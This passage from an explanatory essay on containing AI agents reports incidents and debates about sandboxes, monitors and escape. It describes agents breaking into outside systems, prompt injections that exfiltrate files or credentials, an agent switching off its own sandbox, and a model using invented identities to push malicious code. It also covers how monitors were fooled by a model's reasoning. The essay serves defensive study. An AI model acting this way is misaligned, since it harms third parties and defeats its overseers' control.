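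OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Software now checks the actions and written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

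OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It may give less warning in future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its methods for detecting this behaviour after studying this case.

An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can act. One internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert linked the activity to an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders of the July response did not understand why the board mattered. OpenAI is now specifying which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

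OpenAI's investigation found that longer runs and unsolved tasks made agents more likely to use the board. The company is therefore training models to recognise a broken task and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

Removing private shared services does not help if agents can write to a public one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which each agent ran in a virtual machine with internet access. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others attempting the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what the first agent had left. AISI could delete its own virtual machines, but it had to work with GitHub to remove this material.

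### A permitted destination with too many functions

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office product, could connect to very few outside addresses. One was Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its allowlist, and it did not check whose account would receive the data.

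Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This case led Anthropic to treat each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function at the destination.

Containment can also fail through the connection to the model itself. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, discusses a test of nine leading models in a sandbox with restricted network access. Some agents reached other websites through web features that the model's provider offered over the permitted connection. A developer can't block this connection if the agent's loop runs inside the sandbox, but can switch off the extra features or send the requests through a service that permits only the necessary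 ones.

### Trusted software outside the boundary

An agent can also affect the outside world through a file it has permission to write. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven demonstrations involving four coding tools. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, explains that in most of them the agent stayed inside the sandbox. It wrote something in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox, which the user already trusted, then acted on it with the user's permissions.

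The vendors disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Cursor fixed the flaws in its editor. OpenAI fixed one flaw in its coding tool but classed another report as informational. Google considered the flaws described in two reports about its Antigravity editor difficult to exploit, and Pillar listed no fix for either. These were researchers' demonstrations, so they do not show how often attackers use such methods.

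A session reset offers little protection here, because the project folder normally survives it. In one demonstration, the file took effect the next time somebody opened the project, possibly long after the agent's session had ended. Pillar recommends treating any settings file that can start a program as sensitive. Developers can stop the agent from writing such files, or have someone review them as carefully as code. But they need to know which files matter, and Cursor once accepted a settings file designed for another company's product.

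Settings can also cause harm before containment takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking users whether they trusted the project folder. Opening a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's code. Anthropic fixed this by reading project settings only after the user accepts. Tests need to include startup, because a test that began once the sandbox was running would have missed these flaws.

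### A person who passes on a harmful request

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through one of the company's employees. The researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, placed among routine setup instructions. The employee ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude Code sent the credentials 24 times.

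The result shows how reliably this one prompt worked once someone pasted it, not how often employees fall for such messages. Anthropic's defences against prompt injection check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. The company concluded that only limits in the environment would have helped, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection. Asking the user for approval would have been weak protection even without approval fatigue, because the user believed the task was legitimate.

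The investigation created a further risk. Staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Flawed or missing barriers

Anthropic found that its own allowlist proxy had failed in the Cowork case, while the standard software that isolated its virtual machines and containers had been dependable. It concluded that the weakest layer is often the one a company builds itself. But OpenAI's package store was an established product from another company, and agents still found previously unknown flaws in it. METR believes the store's makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating. Whether people have tested a component for its specific job is therefore a better guide to its reliability than its age.

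Even well-tested software fails if developers misconfigure it. In the test of nine models, agents got past a filter through a gap that the software's documentation had warned about for ten years. Newer models in the same test did not find the gap, but CoSAI warns against relying on this, because developers can remove a model's safety training. A barrier also offers little protection if the agent can change the barrier's settings. CoSAI describes a case in which Claude Code, blocked from running a program, switched off its own sandbox.

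Containment has sometimes failed because the barrier was never in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests left them connected to the internet, although the instructions stated otherwise. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one run, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

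Anthropic found these six runs only by reviewing 141,006 old ones after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. That is about one in 23,500, so a trial of a few hundred runs would probably have found nothing. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic identified a fourth incident, from January, in records its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

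Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. Its later investigation found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

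According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules, which it also applies to its own tests:

- Check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and have the model look for ways out under close supervision.
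- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear instruction if the network is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic's own tests use new software that checks each action and can block it before it runs. The software reliably caught the behaviour when the company tried it on the earlier incidents. A separate monitor that reviews runs afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's monitoring also uses models' reasoning, along with their actions, so it could make the same mistake.

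### Harm within permitted authority

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a consumer's AI agent had cancelled a stranger's gym reservation while trying to book a class. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking system, which did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. CoSAI distinguishes this from a containment failure. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach the booking system, but preventing this cancellation also required a limit on whose bookings the agent could change.

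CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends judging each request by who is making it, what action they want to take, what it would affect, and under what conditions. For the gym, a suitable rule would let an agent cancel a booking only if it belongs to the member the agent represents. Either the gym's system or a proxy on the user's side has to enforce this rule. A rule in the harness that only allows or blocks the "cancel booking" tool would treat the two reservations the same way.

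CoSAI also wants systems to keep an agent's own permissions separate from those it borrows from a user, and to record both identities with each request. Otherwise, an agent that serves several people might use one person's access to answer another's question. When one agent delegates work to a second, the second agent's permissions must not exceed the first's:

R(second) ⊆ R(first)

Here R is the set of permitted actions, including whose data each action may affect. If the mail agent asks a second agent to follow up on an unpaid invoice, the second agent might get access only to messages from one customer. If the mail system can't restrict access that narrowly, CoSAI says it should refuse the request rather than grant access to the whole mailbox. When the owner withdraws the mail agent's permission, the second agent should lose its permission too.

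The distinction is harder to apply to AISI's July incident. CoSAI classes it as a containment failure, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them escaped its sandbox. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. It also crossed a boundary outside AISI's sandbox by getting around some of GitHub's network restrictions.

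AISI had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. It concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access, and it is adding narrower network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution.

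## Can containment hold as AI systems become more capable?

The containment failures so far have come from flaws that people could find and fix. Since long before AI agents existed, some writers have argued that fixing flaws will no longer be enough once the system inside the boundary is smarter than the people who built it.

### A prisoner who thinks faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected people to use the results of superhuman machines safely by confining the machines physically or building rules into them.

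Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against relying on physical barriers to contain an AI. You are locked in your house and can exchange only a little information with your captors, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Within a few years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set you free. Each of those years lasts about 32 seconds for the captors. Vinge guessed that a machine running this fast would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but two weeks would give it about 38,000 years to think. He considered such a machine only the weak form of superhuman intelligence, because it is an ordinary mind running fast.

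Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He did not expect laws to help, because the economic and military advantages were so large that a ban would just let someone else gain them first.

The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, remembers everything for years, and knows the captors well enough to mislead them. A session reset removes the long memory. If the captors wiped the prisoner's mind after every second of their own time, the prisoner would have a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to carry out each plan. That is still plenty of time to compose a misleading message, and the captors would keep any advice they had already written down. Resets would therefore shorten the planning without making the advice safe to follow.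 The prisoner couldn't learn missing facts about the captors just by thinking for longer, but a model trained on huge amounts of human writing would start out knowing a lot about people.

### Persuading the gatekeeper

Vinge's prisoner escapes by influencing a person. In 2002 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing whether an AI could do the same through typed conversation alone. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse every request. To win, Yudkowsky had to get the gatekeeper to freely decide to let the AI out. He could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count.

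Yudkowsky won both games that year, for stakes of $10 and $20. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky has revealed only that he used no clever trick.

Three releases in five games show that a person playing the AI can sometimes persuade the gatekeeper to release it. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the gatekeepers volunteered and nobody else can examine what persuaded them. Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal. Others have since repeated the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, lists one game as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, so not all the reported wins went to the AI.

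The game also differs from a real case. A superhuman AI might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a real gatekeeper could end the conversation or ask colleagues for advice, and would have much more than $20 to lose.

With today's products, an agent often doesn't need to persuade anyone. Claude Code's users approved almost every permission request, and one Anthropic employee ran a harmful prompt that seemed to come from a colleague. One remedy is to let nobody make exceptions while the agent is running. In the first version of Claude Cowork, according to Anthropic, no component outside the virtual machine could lift the machine's restrictions for a particular command, so neither a tired user nor a persuasive instruction could obtain an exception. But people still decided which folders to share, and an attacker could try to influence that decision.

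### A proof about all programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that containment faces a more fundamental problem than human weakness. The paper defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It calls such a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

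This strategy needs a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people. The proof that no such checker can exist relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

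The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker, Harm, exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this part can do no harm. When T finishes, HaltHarm does something that harms people.
3. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts, which means that

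   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true ⇔ T halts on I

4. Anyone could now solve the halting problem by asking Harm about HaltHarm. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and his co-authors must also assume that its program can simulate any other program, that the state of the world can supply any input, and that the machine has at least one operation that harms people. A checker for such a machine would have to handle every case in the proof.

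Co-author Iyad Rahwan is quoted in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* as saying that the result in effect makes the containment algorithm "unusable". The paper is more cautious and allows for approximate checkers, whose error rate could at best be arbitrarily small but never zero. Engineers already work with error rates above zero, so the paper's conclusion leaves them much more room to work on containment.

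### How far the proof reaches

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is easy to predict, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also argued that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, but accepted that a complex AI might still be very hard to predict in practice.

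The theorem also leaves room for containment because Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to permit everything harmless as well as stop everything harmful. Their proof does not apply to a checker that may refuse harmless programs. A checker that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. The water tank's shield lies between that checker and one that permits everything harmless.

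The proof also works only if HaltHarm can carry out a harmful operation. If the mail agent can only label messages, its model can perform any calculation, but the only action it can take with the result is to label a message. The developer then has to work out what harm labels can do, rather than analyze every possible program. Baheri and Wei's bound on irreversible harm removes the need to predict the model's computations in the same way.

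Ending the session after a fixed number of steps also changes the question. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever halt, but running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. This check may take too long to be useful when the limit is large. The original problem also returns if a program can save its progress and continue in the next session, so the reset has to erase that progress.

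Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restrictions of this kind defeat the purpose of building the machine. Software that engineers can fully verify does narrow jobs such as train scheduling. A superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need general programming languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input.

Their objection is about usefulness, so it leaves open whether a system with few actions can be contained. The theorem shows that no advance check on a fully general machine can be perfect. People already accept this for ordinary computers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and his co-authors noted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet everyone is confident enough to open apps. They doubted that this confidence should extend to a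 superintelligence, since systems that learn are harder to predict. They may be right, but their doubt is a judgement about AI and does not follow from the proof.

### Is an ordinary sandbox enough?

Security specialists disagree about whether containment holds for AI systems that already exist. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company told OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded three times, even though the researcher updated the software between attempts. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier endorsed the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a capable agent.

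Anthropic, by contrast, reported in May that the standard isolation software in its products had held. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic was describing ordinary use, in which few agents would have attacked the virtual machine itself, while the agent in the Trail of Bits test was told to escape. The test therefore shows the model's ability to escape rather than its inclination to. Although it involved only one person's machine, it is still the better guide for anyone designing a sandbox, because a sandbox that holds only when agents don't try to escape adds little to the protection that training provides. Trail of Bits also blamed the amount of software that an agent inside the virtual machine can interact with, including features as innocuous as a display. That suggests trying a much smaller virtual machine before giving up on virtual machines altogether.

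In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to judge between two camps in the wider argument. Security engineers in one camp say that they know how to build sandboxes that work and that AI companies have failed to build them. Alignment researchers in the other, who try to give AI systems the right aims, say that no sandbox will stop a sufficiently intelligent agent, so the agent must not aim to cause harm in the first place.

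Judging by the record so far, Green sides with the engineers. He thinks AI companies have handled containment so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure are at fault. In his view, part of OpenAI's problem was organisational, because its security chief's team handled products while the escapes happened in research. He will believe the company has fixed this when he hears clear statements from someone with the authority to overrule its researchers.

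But Green doesn't expect good engineering to be enough. Agents need information from websites, databases and tools, so he compares their sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The sandbox forces all the traffic through one opening, where it has to be inspected. There is too much for people to read, so other models have to inspect it, and these will usually be cheaper and less capable than the agents they guard. Since the developer has to trust these models, Green calls the arrangement "just another version of the alignment problem". He cites METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing when it read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

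This argument is strongest when the gate has to allow many kinds of action. Green quotes an OpenAI security engineer who describes research environments that may contain hundreds of tools and that thousands of researchers keep changing. Any change can undermine the assumptions behind an earlier security review. The mail agent needs far fewer actions, and if it can only file messages, ordinary software can check every call without a warden. Where a warden is necessary, it has to recognise forbidden actions but doesn't have to match the agent at every task. Developers can measure how often it recognises them by testing it on known violations.

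Finally, Green argues that a planted instruction could spread between agents while each one stays in its sandbox. Agents tend to obey the text they are given, whoever wrote it, so the instruction could tell each agent to pass it on by email or chat. OpenAI researchers have shown that models can spread such instructions, although Green knows of no case outside research. Meta's personal agent, Muse, keeps credentials and safety checks outside its container, but Green still expects such an instruction to spread among Muse agents eventually.

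Takashita's threshold for agents that start other agents also applies to such an outbreak. If each affected agent sends the instruction to b others and each recipient obeys with probability p, the outbreak tends to die out when bp is below 1. With 50 recipients per agent, fewer than 2% would have to obey for the outbreak to die out. Training can lower p, and limiting how many recipients an agent may write to lowers b. Resetting the agents would help less, because the instruction would still be in their mailboxes.

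*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) argues that all attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. Its examples are public policies and company restrictions, such as export controls, mandatory kill switches and limits on who may use a model. It does not list sandboxes, but one of its reasons also limits what they can achieve. Free, downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and anyone who runs such a model can leave out the sandbox. A company that contained its own agents perfectly would still have to defend itself against other people's agents.

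Schneier adds that people can never fully specify a goal in ordinary language, so an agent could always satisfy a request in a way they did not want. This is a reason to rely on limits enforced by software rather than on written instructions. Those limits may still have gaps, because the engineers who write them can also overlook cases.

### Access, isolation and visibility

O'Rahilly and Kaviani, who built Siren, observe that each permission makes an agent more useful and its mistakes potentially more serious. More capable models are also harder to contain because they are better at finding ways out of containment, and they can do more once they escape.

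Anthropic distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Containment is meant to cap the damage. If a serious failure has probability p and would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is p × L. If better training halves p but wider access triples L, the expected loss rises by half, even though the agent fails less often.

The company sets that ceiling, however, and can raise it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine because it made developers more productive. Anthropic also argued that more is lost by not using agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. It has sometimes resisted this pressure. In April it decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release, though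 it expected that similarly capable models could appropriately be released more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

Vinge predicted this competitive pressure, but containment can sometimes make a product more useful. Claude Code's sandbox removed most of its permission prompts, and Anthropic supplies a ready-made container in which the agent can run without any approvals, so a programmer who trusts the container can leave the agent to work alone.

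Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for watching it. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, confined the agent but also kept out companies' security software. Anthropic moved tool servers out of the virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit inside it. A developer could put the monitor inside the machine, but an agent that took over the machine might tamper with the monitor. Checking each call and connection at the boundary avoids both problems, but it doesn't show what happens between them.

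Tight isolation can also make tests less realistic. Green points out that an agent in a sealed environment can easily tell that it is in one.

The controls that OpenAI has added since July use computing power, among other resources, but they are worthwhile if they work independently, as intended. Three barriers that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all fail together 0.1% of the time. If a more capable model doubles each failure rate to 20%, the combined rate rises eightfold, to 0.8%. But if there is a 2% chance that a single weakness, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three at once, the combined rate is at least 2% no matter how strong each barrier is.

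Schneier wants defenders to have the most capable models, even though he concedes that enabling defence also enables attack. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to analyse the attack, because both developers limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead.

### What would change each position

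Most of these positions make predictions that evidence could contradict:

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Vinge: confinement is impractical | A system that clearly outthinks its keepers stays confined for years and remains competitive with unconfined rivals |
| Yudkowsky: a superhuman AI could talk its way out | Gatekeepers with real responsibilities consistently refuse highly persuasive AI systems in recorded trials |
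| Alfonseca and colleagues: no perfect check on a superintelligence is possible | Nothing can refute the theorem, but it would matter less if a superintelligence did valuable work with a few harmless actions |
| Green: a guarded sandbox depends on trusting the warden | Cheap wardens, or ordinary software, reliably stop much more capable agents that need wide access |
| Schneier and Trail of Bits: an ordinary virtual machine is not enough | Capable agents with orders to escape repeatedly fail against up-to-date, off-the-shelf machines |
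| Anthropic: containment caps the damage | An agent in a correctly configured sandbox does far more damage than the design should have allowed |
| OpenAI: several independent controls are safer | One flaw or one stolen password repeatedly defeats several controls together |

A year without an escape would be weak evidence that containment works, because it may mean only that no agent tried. Developers can get better evidence by instructing each new model to escape from the same small, hardened sandbox, with the same time and computing budget, and fixing every flaw it finds. If successive models take longer and longer to escape, the security engineers are probably right that well-built containment can keep up with more capable models. If each new model finds new flaws as quickly as the last, developers should expect the sandbox to fail and limit what an agent could reach after escaping.
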